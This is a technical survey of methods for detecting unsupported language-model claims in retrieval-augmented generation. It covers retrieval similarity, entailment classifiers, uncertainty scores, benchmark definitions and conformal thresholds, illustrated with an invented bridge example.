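# Retrieval alignment, entailment, generation uncertainty and linguistic cues as signals of unsupported language model claims

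## Unsupported claims and the four kinds of signal used to find them

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can write fluently about a document whether or not the document supports what it writes, and a reader often cannot tell the difference from the answer alone. Some programs for detecting unsupported claims compare each statement in an answer with the source text. Others examine the answer's wording or how uncertain the model's predictions were as it wrote.

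Research papers mostly call unsupported claims hallucinations. *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output that read well in the target language but had little to do with the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to passages in a summary that the article does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the word later widened to cover fluent but factually wrong statements, with or without a source document. Both meanings are still in use, often under the same name and sometimes in the same paper.

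The older meaning fits retrieval-augmented generation, a common way to build question-answering systems. A search engine uses the user's question to fetch a few passages from a collection of documents. The model receives these passages with the question and writes an answer that should be based on them. The evidence is the text that the model received, or that a later search retrieved for checking. A claim is one statement in the answer that a reader can check on its own.

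An invented example makes the terms concrete. A user asks about a bridge, and the search returns this passage:

> The Velm Bridge opened in 1931. It was designed by Ingrid Moe and is 412 metres long. It was closed for repairs from 1978 to 1980.

The model's answer makes five claims:

- (A) The bridge opened in 1931.
- (B) It was shut for repairs in 1979.
- (C) It is 421 metres long.
- (D) Moe also designed the town hall.
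- (E) It is widely regarded as the country's finest bridge.

The passage supports A almost word for word. It also supports B, though a reader has to notice that a closure from 1978 to 1980 covers 1979. C, D and E are unsupported. C is a contradicted claim because it swaps two digits and so conflicts with the passage. D and E are baseless claims because the passage doesn't mention a town hall or anyone's opinion of the bridge.

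### Unsupported and false

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, express these distinctions in symbols. Let $R$ be the reference text and $c$ a claim. $R \models c$ means that the text gives sufficient evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ means that the text contradicts it. A claim is unsupported if $R \not\models c$, which includes both contradicted claims and claims the text neither supports nor contradicts. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of detection benchmarks, sort propositions the same way and call those neither supported nor contradicted "undetermined". Many papers use "intrinsic" for contradictions and "extrinsic" for baseless additions.

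Whether a claim is supported is separate from whether it is true. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The source text doesn't include the date, so the addition is unsupported, but it may well be true. A supported claim can also be false, as claim A would be if the passage about the Velm Bridge gave the wrong opening year. Truth can change over time while a text stays the same. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists, as an example of a factual contradiction, an answer that 19 member states use the euro, and gives 20 as the correct number. Nineteen was correct until Croatia adopted the euro in January 2023, and 20 became outdated when Bulgaria adopted it in January 2026.

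Valjakka and colleagues measured what happens when a benchmark confuses the two. They wrote down two rules for labelling an answer as a hallucination:

$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff \text{some claim } c \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff \text{some claim } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and untrue}$$

"Specific" covers things like dates, names and numbers. Both rules flag the bridge answer because of C. Without C, the faithfulness rule would still flag it because of D and E, but the factual rule's result would depend on whether Moe designed the town hall, since E is too vague to count under that rule.

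The researchers took 300 questions from three question-answering datasets, generated answers with three small open models, and had a person label all 900 answers by the factual rule. They then tested automatic labellers on the same answers, including an NLI (natural language inference) model, a classifier that compares a premise with a hypothesis. Such classifiers typically choose between three labels: entailment, when a reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true; contradiction; and neutral, when neither applies. These correspond to supported, contradicted and baseless. The premise was the dataset's short reference answer and the hypothesis was the generated answer, which the classifier flagged if the entailment probability fell below 0.5. It flagged 468 of the 499 answers that the human had passed, and missed only 6 of the 401 that the human had marked as hallucinations.

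Most of this poor result comes from the mismatch of rules rather than a faulty classifier. The reference answers are short, and an answer in full sentences usually adds something to them. Language models acting as judges showed the same effect. On the answers from Mistral-7B, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 144 of 147 sound answers when told to check for support from the reference. When told to check for factual errors, it wrongly flagged only 40, but missed 17 real errors where it had previously missed none. Claude Opus 4.7 changed little, with 28 false flags under the first instruction and 24 under the second, so two strong models interpreted the support instruction quite differently. When the researchers cut the extra material out of answers judged under that instruction, the share of sound answers wrongly flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

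The study has no human labels based on the faithfulness rule, so it cannot show how well the NLI model checks support, the task its design suits. This gap matters for retrieval systems because, as Valjakka and colleagues say, faithfulness is often the right target when a system supplies evidence. The reference labels also come from a single annotator, although a second person who labelled 300 of the answers agreed closely (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81, where 1 is perfect).

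### Why scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, counted how far usage has spread. They read 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and sorted each by its definition:

- 40% counted any factual error, however confident or hesitant the model sounded;
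- 35% counted only confident or plausible-sounding errors;
- 21% counted output unfaithful to a supplied document;
- 4% counted answers that contradict themselves.

Only about a fifth of the papers use the sense that matters for retrieval systems. Kim and colleagues classify well-known resources under different senses. They put RAGTruth, a hand-labelled collection of answers written from supplied text, under unfaithful output, and the benchmark HaluEval under any factual error. SelfCheckGPT, a detector that compares repeated answers, goes under confident error. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three said research should separate hallucination from uncertainty, and four said their own work had.

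Kim and colleagues want the field to adopt the confident-error definition, which could have influenced their review, and they had only 24 respondents. But they publish their classification of each paper, so readers can check it. They also use "confabulation" to mean an error that no rephrasing of the question corrects, whereas work on semantic entropy uses the word for wrong answers that change arbitrarily between attempts. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found several overlapping category schemes and presented this as a sign that the field is still settling its terms.

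The number of bad claims in the bridge answer depends on the definition used. A faithfulness benchmark counts C, D and E. Liu and colleagues propose that an answer hallucinates only when at least one of its claims is false according to a stated reference, and they allow "unknown" as a third verdict. If the passage is the only reference, C is false and D and E are unknown. A benchmark of factual errors can't produce a count until someone finds out about the town hall. Liu and colleagues ask what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has reduced, which nobody can say without knowing the definition. They also describe a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might mark that answer wrong, while a researcher of general question answering might mark it right.

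Hesitant answers cause a similar but less obvious problem, because benchmarks treat them differently. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, labels a cautious answer as no hallucination. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of 17 datasets and 16 detectors, leave abstentions out of the scoring. Kim and colleagues give them a separate category, which their results justify. They tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on factual questions without supplied documents, and answers that openly expressed uncertainty received the highest average hallucination score (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), compared with 0.54 for errors that no rephrasing corrected and 0.43 for errors that some rephrasing corrected. A benchmark that counts "I'm not sure" as a hallucination will therefore make such detectors look better than they are. Refusals also distort measurements of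 models. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that declines every question earns a faithfulness score of 100%.

Even with an agreed definition, a score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. Belikova and Rykov give three reasons for this besides the choice of labels.

Benchmarks differ first in the unit they label, which can be a whole answer, a single claim or the specific words at fault. *HalluScore* labels a sound answer with a partly inaccurate detail "no hallucination" and marks the detail separately, while under the factual rule of Valjakka and colleagues, one wrong detail fails the whole answer.

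The choice of metric can affect a detector's score as much. Belikova and Rykov took 376 cases in which one annotator had marked a narrower stretch of text than the others had marked between them, and scored that annotator as if they were a detector. The score was 0.03 for exact boundary matching, 0.61 for character overlap, and 1.00 for a measure that accepts any marking inside the reference.

The datasets also differ in how their errors arose. RAGTruth collects mistakes that models made while doing the task normally. PsiloQA provokes mistakes by withholding context that the model needs, and HaluEval has a model write hallucinated responses on purpose. Detectors may pick up traces of how these deliberate errors were produced, and Belikova and Rykov warn that success in detecting them might not carry over to natural errors.

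*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) lists the properties a good detection benchmark should have and finds that no existing benchmark has all of them. Its experiments on retrieval benchmarks also show that label noise lowers detector performance.

### From an answer to a flag

A typical detector splits the answer into claims, computes features for each claim, combines them into a score, and compares the score with a threshold. A feature is a number calculated from the question, the evidence and the answer.

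When an answer is split into claims, pronouns must be replaced, because "It was shut for repairs in 1979" is useless to a search engine until "it" becomes "the Velm Bridge". The way the answer is split also changes the result. As separate claims, three of the five statements about the bridge are unsupported, or 60%. If the splitter combines A and C into "The bridge, which opened in 1931, is 421 metres long", three of four are unsupported, or 75%, even though the answer is the same. Belikova and Rykov therefore treat splitting as part of the detector.

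Features come from a few standard tools. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a piece of text, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists, $u$ and $v$, line up:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

For $u = (3,4)$ and $v = (4,3)$, the numerator is 24 and the denominator is 25, so the similarity is 0.96. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,-3)$, it is 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and many search engines rank passages by the same calculation. Swapping the claim and the passage doesn't change their similarity, but it can change whether one entails the other. For example, a closure from 1978 to 1980 entails a closure in 1979, but not the reverse.

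Other features come from the model's own probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. As Li and colleagues write it, the probability of a whole answer $A$ to an input $Q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$P(A \mid Q) = \prod_{j} P(q_j \mid q_{<j})$$

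The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a joint probability of 0.36. Longer answers have lower probabilities because they multiply more factors, so detectors often use perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The perplexity in this example is about 1.41, and it would be 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1. High perplexity means that the model gave the wording a low probability. The fact may be in doubt, or there may have been several good ways to phrase it.

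A detector can also ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how much the answers disagree.

The third step combines several features into one score, using either a hand-written rule or a small classifier trained on labelled examples. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025), for example, feeds measurements of the model's internal state and characteristics of the output text to a classifier built from decision trees, using 37,500 sampled question-answering examples. To give a verdict on the whole answer, the detector must also combine the scores of its claims. Flagging an answer if any claim scores badly can give a different verdict from flagging it if the average score is bad. A detector that scores only whole answers cannot identify which claim is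 wrong.

### The four families

| Family | What it reads | Access it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval alignment | Claim and retrieved text: closeness in meaning, shared words, names and numbers | Text only | Low: embeddings or simple counts |
| Entailment | Claim as hypothesis, retrieved text as premise | Text only | One run of an NLI model for each pair of claim and passage |
| Generation uncertainty | Probabilities of the answer's tokens, or disagreement among repeated answers | Token probabilities, repeated answers, or both | Very little if the model already returns probabilities; several extra answers per question otherwise |
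| Linguistic anomaly cues | Wording of the answer alone: repetition, unusual length, unexplained precision, overconfident phrasing | Text only | Lowest: counts and word lists |

Many commercial models return only text, which limits the methods a user can run. Li and colleagues distinguish black-box methods, which need only text, gray-box methods, which also need token probabilities, and white-box methods, which read the network's internal states. Methods that use repeated answers fall into more than one of these categories. SelfCheckGPT compares the text of several answers and so counts as black-box, but someone must be able to query the model again. Semantic entropy groups repeated answers by meaning, and Li and colleagues class it as gray-box because their version also uses the probabilities of the answers.

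When the model that wrote an answer is closed, a detector can use signals from a second model instead. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) describes a detector that runs the finished answer through a separate open model to obtain eighteen features, so the same detector can be used with any generator. The model whose probabilities a detector uses is called the scoring model, and it can differ from the model that wrote the answer. Belikova and Rykov accept this substitution if researchers report it, because the probabilities then measure how unlikely the answer is under the scoring model rather than under the generator.

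The resource requirements in the table apply when the evidence is already available, as it is in a retrieval system. Li and colleagues report that acquiring evidence often accounts for most of the resources a detector uses, and text-only methods may need searches, judge models or repeated answers that a description such as "small classifier" leaves out. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) notes that its own detector is a simple logistic classifier but that its features require several generated answers.

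The reason to use several kinds of signal is that they fail on different claims. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compared several types of detector and found none that did best on every benchmark. Uncertainty was weak at detecting errors that the model makes confidently and repeats consistently, and comparison with outside evidence was the most direct remedy. However, Alansari and Luqman stress that a detector that relies on retrieval is only as good as the retrieved text.

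### Reading the results

Suppose a detector scores eight claims, giving higher scores to more doubtful ones. The four unsupported claims get 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and the four supported claims get 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1.

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags three of the four unsupported claims. Its recall, which some papers call coverage, is 75%. It also flags one of the four supported claims, for a false positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 raises recall to 100% and the false positive rate to 75%.

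Li and colleagues' main metric, AUROC, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random unsupported item scores higher than a random supported one. The eight claims form sixteen pairs of one unsupported and one supported claim. The unsupported claim scores higher in eleven of them, so the AUROC is 0.69. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

None of these numbers accounts for how common unsupported claims are, which strongly affects what share of a detector's alarms are false. The proxy-analyzer paper puts hallucination rates in retrieval systems at 5 to 20% on specialised tasks. If 5% of 1,000 answers are bad, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate flags 40 of the 50 bad answers and 95 of the 950 good ones, so about 70% of its alarms are false. Published detectors often allow higher false positive rates than that. *The Detectability Gap* allows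 up to 30%, and its detector then reaches a recall of 66%, 69% and 88% on three question-answering datasets.

Calibration applies to scores that are meant as probabilities. If a calibrated detector gives 100 claims an 80% chance of being unsupported, about 80 of them are. A detector can rank claims well without being calibrated. Halving every score in the example of eight claims leaves the AUROC at 0.69, because the order stays the same, but the threshold of 0.5 that caught three unsupported claims now catches none.

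## Similarity between answer and retrieved text: a test on four datasets

An answer that keeps to the retrieved passage usually repeats its names and figures, uses many of the same words, and has an embedding that points in a similar direction. Retrieval alignment features measure this resemblance, and detectors use a poor match as a sign that a claim is unsupported.

### How the features work

The embedding version compares the answer with each sentence of the evidence and keeps the best match. If $r$ is the answer, $d_1, \dots, d_m$ are the evidence sentences and $f$ is the embedding network, the score is

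$$1 - \max_{j} \cos\bigl(f(r), f(d_j)\bigr)$$

An answer whose closest sentence has a similarity of 0.85 scores 0.15, and a higher score means a more doubtful answer. The formula uses the best match rather than the average because one sentence is often enough to support a claim, even if the rest of the passage is unrelated. However, a claim that depends on two sentences together may match neither well.

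The same calculation can be applied to each sentence of the answer separately. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (2024) describes a version that finds each answer sentence's highest similarity to the retrieved text and treats the sentence with the lowest value as the possible hallucination. This helps with long answers, where several well-matched sentences can keep the overall score high despite a poorly matched one.

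Word overlap is cruder. A program drops function words such as "the", "was" and "also", then computes the share of the claim's remaining words that occur in the evidence:

$$\text{overlap}(c, D) = \frac{|W(c) \cap W(D)|}{|W(c)|}$$

Here $W(c)$ and $W(D)$ are the sets of content words in the claim and the evidence. Token grounding instead measures the share of the answer's tokens that have no close match in the evidence. A close match can be an identical word, a similar spelling or a similar embedding. A novelty check lists the names and numbers in the claim that the evidence doesn't contain.

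Word overlap and the number check give these results for the five claims about the Velm Bridge, with pronouns left as they are:

| Claim | Status | Words found | Words not found | Overlap | New number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Supported | bridge, opened, 1931 | none | 3/3 | none |
| B | Supported | repairs | shut, 1979 | 1/3 | 1979 |
| C | Contradicted | metres, long | 421 | 2/3 | 421 |
| D | Baseless | Moe, designed | town, hall | 2/4 | none |
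| E | Baseless | bridge | widely, regarded, country's, finest | 1/5 | none |

Overlap correctly ranks A highest and E lowest, but it scores B, a supported paraphrase, below C, which the passage contradicts. C copies the passage except for one number, while B uses "shut" for "closed" and names a year inside a range. Replacing "it" with "the Velm Bridge" raises B to 3/5 and C to 4/5, so any threshold low enough to pass B still passes C.

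The number check catches C but wrongly flags B, because neither 421 nor 1979 appears in the passage. It passes D and E, which contain no numbers. A check for new names passes them too, since the passage mentions Moe and "town hall" isn't a proper name.

Token grounding can help B if the program counts "shut" as a near match for "closed". Matching numbers this loosely is risky, because 421 and 412 also look alike. The program can match words loosely and numbers exactly, but it will then flag rounded figures, converted units and dates inside a range.

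*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares a word-overlap score with human judgments, although the score measures overlap with short reference answers rather than retrieved passages. The score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong if it scored below 0.3. Three people judged 200 answers that a Mistral model gave to questions from Google searches. ROUGE-L flagged 96% of the answers that people considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The sample deliberately included many cases where ROUGE-L disagreed with a language-model judge, so these figures probably exaggerate its error rate in ordinary use. The researchers attribute the errors to answer length, paraphrase and accidental word matches.

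### Checking each name and number separately

A more elaborate method, described in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026), applies several of these features to each named entity, number and noun phrase in an answer. The noun phrases would include "town hall" in claim D. For each of these mentions, the program searches the retrieved text by keyword and by embedding, and selects the most relevant stretch of text as the main evidence.

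It then computes three scores. The identity score is 1 if the mention appears in the evidence word for word, and otherwise measures how closely the words match. The semantic score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. The consistency score compares the numbers in the mention $s$ with those in the evidence $e$:

$$\text{Con}(s,e) = \frac{|N(s) \cap N(e)|}{|N(s) \cup N(e)|}$$

A weighted sum of the three gives a support score. By default, the identity, semantic and consistency weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for names, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 for numbers, and 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 for noun phrases. The program adds a bonus if the evidence contains key terms from the question and subtracts a penalty if simple pattern rules find a direct conflict.

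Suppose the mention is "1931" from claim A and the semantic score is 0.6. If the main evidence is the first sentence of the passage, identity and consistency are both 1, and the support score is $0.25 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.90$ before any bonus. If the main evidence is the whole passage, which contains four numbers, consistency falls to 1/4 and the support score falls to about 0.53, though the claim is just as well supported. The consistency score is 0 for both the 1979 in B and the 421 in C, so it distinguishes the supported claim from the contradicted one no better than the simple number check does.

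Jia and colleagues add a stability test to filter out accidental matches. The program recalculates support after each of four changes to the text and keeps the lowest result. Three changes affect only formatting, such as capitals, punctuation and spaces. The fourth removes the strongest piece of evidence, which is a severe test for a fact the evidence mentions only once. For example, if only one sentence gives the bridge's opening year, removing it makes claim A look fragile.

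Removing the stability test nevertheless lowered AUROC more than removing any other single component. With LLaMA2-13B, the average AUROC over three datasets was 0.876 for the full method, 0.820 without stability, 0.836 without consistency, 0.841 without the semantic score and 0.851 without identity.

Jia and colleagues used the alignment scores to mark unsupported names and numbers in training answers, then fine-tuned a language model to add such marks itself. On RAGTruth, the resulting detectors had AUROCs of 0.82, 0.82 and 0.88 with three different base models. Their average AUROC over the three datasets was 0.02 to 0.03 higher than that of the strongest competing method. For individual names and numbers on RAGTruth, the AUROC was lower, at 0.77 to 0.78. The experiments don't show how well the alignment scores would do without the trained model, so they are weak evidence that similarity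 alone can identify unsupported claims.

### A threshold set on known errors

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but anyone using the detector has to choose a threshold. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) measured how many good answers a similarity detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the bad ones.

The detector computes three scores for each answer, and higher values are more doubtful in all of them:

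- the embedding distance to the closest evidence sentence;
- one minus the entailment probability from an NLI model;
- the share of the answer's content tokens that have little overlap with the evidence.

The final score $S$ is their average. An answer with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 gets 0.2.

Sinha chooses the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known labels to limit a chosen kind of error. Sinha scores $n$ answers known to be unsupported and takes the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold. The detector then flags every new answer that scores at least as high.

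If a new unsupported answer comes from the same source as the known ones, its score is equally likely to fall into any of $n+1$ positions among theirs. The detector misses it only if it falls into one of the lowest $k$ positions. Ignoring ties,

$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{k}{n+1}$$

With 19 known unsupported answers and the lowest score as the threshold, the chance of a miss is 1/20, or 5%.

To keep the chance of a miss at or below a limit $\alpha$, $k$ must be $\alpha(n+1)$ rounded down. For $n = 600$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $\alpha(n+1)$ is 30.05, so rounding down gives a chance of 30/601, or 4.99%. The first version of Sinha's paper rounds up, which gives 31/601, or 5.16%, slightly above the promised 5% limit. The difference is too small to affect the results. A revision posted a day later counts from the other end of the list and would give 30/601, but its written rule flags low scores even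 though it defines high scores as suspicious.

The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of known errors. Nearly half of such sets would produce a threshold that catches slightly less than 95% of new errors. Sinha measured 95.8% on one dataset and 94.5% on another. The guarantee applies only if future errors resemble the known ones, and it doesn't limit how many good answers the detector flags.

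That number depends on the unsupported answers that most resemble their evidence. In the bridge example, C has an overlap of 2/3, so a word-overlap detector can catch all three unsupported claims only if it flags every claim with an overlap of 2/3 or less, which includes B.

Other researchers apply conformal methods to individual claims. *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality* (2025) describes a system that removes doubtful claims from an answer. Using information from the retrieval system allowed it to keep up to 60% more good claims than a direct application of conformal prediction, with the same reliability guarantee. *CiteGuard* converts each match between claim and evidence into a p-value, which estimates how often an unsupported claim would match its evidence at least as well. It uses these values to control the share of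 unsupported claims among those it keeps, whereas Sinha's threshold controls the share of unsupported answers it misses.

### Results on the four datasets

Sinha set a separate threshold for each dataset, always aiming for 95% recall:

| Dataset | Source of the unsupported answers | False positive rate | Size of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wrong answers taken from other documents | 0% | 95% confidence interval 0% to 1% |
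| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 50% | 92% of the dataset is unsupported, leaving few supported items |
| RAGTruth | Answers from GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral models | 88% | 65 supported items in the test; interval 77% to 95% |
| HaluEval | Responses written by ChatGPT | 100% | 95% confidence interval 99% to 100% |

The detector is useless on HaluEval. It wrongly flags 100% of supported answers and catches 94.5% of unsupported ones, while flagging every answer would catch all the unsupported ones with no more false alarms.

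Yet the same average score had an AUROC of 0.81 on HaluEval, which looks respectable. The entailment scores show how both results are possible. Supported answers had a mean entailment probability of 0.93, and unsupported answers had a mean of 0.42. Many unsupported answers scored close to 0 and were easy to catch, but some scored close to 1. To catch 95% of unsupported answers using entailment alone, the detector had to flag every answer with a probability below about 0.999, which included nearly all the supported ones.

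A different way of combining the scores, a logistic regression trained on 200 separate examples, raised the AUROC to 0.83 but left the false positive rate at 100%. Sinha also reports failures with a newer OpenAI embedding model and with cross-encoders, which process both texts together instead of embedding them separately.

A language model did much better on part of the same data. Sinha gave GPT-4o-mini 200 HaluEval responses with their source documents and asked for a one-word verdict on each. It wrongly flagged 7% of the supported responses (confidence interval 3.4% to 13.7%) but caught only 67% of the unsupported ones. At about the same recall, the embedding-based detector wrongly flagged about 78% of the supported responses. The 7% can't be fairly compared with the 100% in the table, because the experiment doesn't show GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate at 95% recall.

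The revised paper lists the judge's 7% false positive rate in a column for 95% recall, although the judge's recall is 67%, and gives it an AUROC of 0.94. For a judge that answers only yes or no, AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of supported answers it passes, which here is $(0.67 + 0.93)/2 = 0.80$. The first version also puts the judge's cost at about two cents for 200 answers, while the revision puts it at 1.5 cents per answer, about 150 times as much. The revision's warning that reliable checking is expensive depends on the higher figure.

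### Whether similarity fails in general

Sinha concludes that similarity to the evidence is not a sufficient test of faithfulness, and advises against using cosine similarity for safety. The conclusion about sufficiency is well founded, and claims B and C are enough to illustrate it. Sinha's broader claim, that similarity works on artificial errors but fails on real ones, has much weaker support. It comes from a single-author preprint that calls the Natural Questions errors synthetic and the HaluEval errors real, but HaluEval's unsupported answers are also artificial, because its creators instructed ChatGPT to write them.

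The two datasets differ more clearly in how close the errors are to the evidence. A wrong answer from another document usually has different names and a different topic, so the 0% false positive rate on Natural Questions mainly shows that similarity detects off-topic answers. RAGTruth is better evidence of failure in practice because its errors arose while models were doing ordinary tasks. Even the lower end of the confidence interval for its false positive rate is 77%, far too high for most uses.

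*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), also a single-author preprint, found a very different result on 10,000 HaluEval question-answering examples. Cosine similarity between question and answer, without the evidence, had an AUROC of 0.941. A detector that flags every supported answer at 95% recall can't have an AUROC above 0.95, so Marín's score could fail as badly as Sinha's only if it separated the remaining answers almost perfectly.

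Marín also tested a measure that uses the evidence. It divides the angle between the answer's and the question's embeddings by the angle between the answer's and the evidence's. A score above 1 means that the answer is closer to the evidence than to the question. For example, an answer at 60 degrees from the question and 50 degrees from the evidence scores 1.2. This ratio had an average AUROC of 0.805 over five embedding models. It did worse than the measure that doesn't use the evidence, which is a strange result for a test of faithfulness.

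This is probably because HaluEval's unsupported answers differ from the correct ones in ways that have little to do with being unsupported. Marín thinks a method with very high scores on HaluEval is probably detecting traces of the instruction to write something false. *The Illusion of Progress* warns that answer length alone can be a strong signal, a pattern that also appears on HaluEval. The dataset is therefore poor evidence of whether similarity works.

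Sinha also counts entailment as a kind of semantic similarity, which hides an important difference. Claim C is almost a copy of a sentence in the passage, so it gets a high similarity score, but an NLI model that detects the changed number should label it a contradiction. On HaluEval, the entailment score had an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.72 for embedding distance and 0.65 for token grounding. It failed at 95% recall, but Sinha tested only one general-purpose NLI model. The paper cites but does not test HALT-RAG, a calibrated classifier that combines entailment with word overlap.

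Sinha's explanation for why modern models make such plausible errors is also untested. Sinha attributes these errors to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people prefer, and argues that people prefer fluent and confident answers. This may be right, but the experiments don't compare the same model before and after this training, and the four datasets differ in many other respects.

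### Errors that keep the words

Marín offers a better explanation of when embeddings fail. Developers usually train embedding networks on pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer, so that both texts in a pair get similar embeddings. This training rewards a shared topic and vocabulary, whether or not the text is true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both natural replies to a question about Australia's capital, so a network trained this way will put both close to the question. Marín presents this as a working hypothesis and does not prove that it holds for every embedding network.

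Marín tested embedding similarity on errors that no language model had written. A person without expert knowledge answered 212 questions from memory, and Marín paired each false answer with a correct one of similar length. An embedding model succeeded on a pair if it placed the correct answer closer to the question than the false one, so guessing would succeed on 50% of pairs. Four models succeeded on 69% to 78%, compared with 88% to 97% on a sample from HaluEval.

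The success rate was 88% for questions about how the world works but only 57% for technical questions whose answers follow a standard form. One false answer described the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a way of correcting protein folding, which brought in words from a different part of biology. Another described the database command GROUP BY as a way of splitting a query among machines, which sounds much like a correct description. One person wrote all the false answers, and the test compared them with questions rather than with retrieved text. Still, the pattern fits the bridge example, where an error is harder to detect when it changes fewer words.

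Four more statements about the bridge separate the errors that alignment features catch from those they miss. All four are unsupported:

| Statement | Type of error | Overlap | New names or numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Tarn Bridge opened in 1954. | Different subject and date | 2/4 | Tarn, 1954 |
| The bridge has not opened. | Negation | 2/2 | none |
| The bridge opened in 1980. | Right number, wrong event | 3/3 | none |
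| Moe closed the bridge. | Altered relation | 3/3 | none |

Only the first one looks suspicious. The other three use only words from the passage, so word overlap gives them the same perfect score as claim A. Embeddings partly reflect word order and negation, but a shared topic and vocabulary can easily outweigh a single "not". Checking names and numbers catches many small edits that embeddings miss, including the swapped digits in C, as long as the edit introduces a new name or number.

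An example from Jia and colleagues has the same problem. The question asks which of two mountains is taller, and the retrieved text gives 7,821 metres for Masherbrum and 7,823 metres for Khunyang Chhish. The answer gives both heights correctly but says Masherbrum is taller. Every name and number in it comes from the evidence, so a novelty check misses the error. The fine-tuned detector flagged the answer, but marked both "Masherbrum" and "7821 m" as unsupported, although the height matches the text.

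## Entailment checked sentence by sentence: SummaC and its successors

Word overlap gives "Moe closed the bridge" a perfect score against the passage about the Velm Bridge, because it ignores who did what. An NLI model processes the passage and the claim together and uses word order, so it can treat this statement differently from "Moe designed the bridge". Its reliability at this depends on its training examples and on how much text it processes at once.

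### What an NLI model computes

Developers train NLI models on pairs of short texts with human labels. For two widely used collections, SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one sentence that had to be true given the premise, one that might be true and one that couldn't be. These became the examples of entailment, neutral and contradiction. Given a new pair, the network computes a score for each label, $z_E$, $z_N$ and $z_C$, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. For entailment,

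$$P(E) = \frac{e^{z_E}}{e^{z_E} + e^{z_N} + e^{z_C}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the label people chose.

An entailment probability of 0.67 therefore estimates how likely "entailment" is to be the right label for this pair. It doesn't mean that the text supports two thirds of the claim, or that the claim has a 67% chance of being true in the world. A low value can mean either that the text contradicts the claim or that it doesn't mention the matter, so a detector that uses only $P(E)$ can't distinguish claim C from claim D.

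### From whole documents to pairs of sentences

Early attempts to check summaries used the whole article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) describes two results from 2019 and 2020. Choosing among candidate summaries with an NLI model could increase the number of errors, and off-the-shelf models classified summaries with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

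SummaC attributes the poor performance of NLI models at detecting inconsistent summaries to a mismatch in length. The models learn mostly from pairs of sentences, and in pilot experiments they failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. They can also fail on short documents. In one example with four document sentences and three summary sentences, an NLI model gave the whole summary an entailment probability of 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

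SummaC instead runs the model on every pair of one document sentence and one summary sentence. The entailment probabilities form a matrix $E$, with a row for each document sentence and a column for each summary sentence. In the same example, they are:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
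| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column and averages the results:

$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max_i E_{ij}$$

The column maxima are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and their mean is 0.67. Without the unsupported third sentence, the mean would be 0.985.

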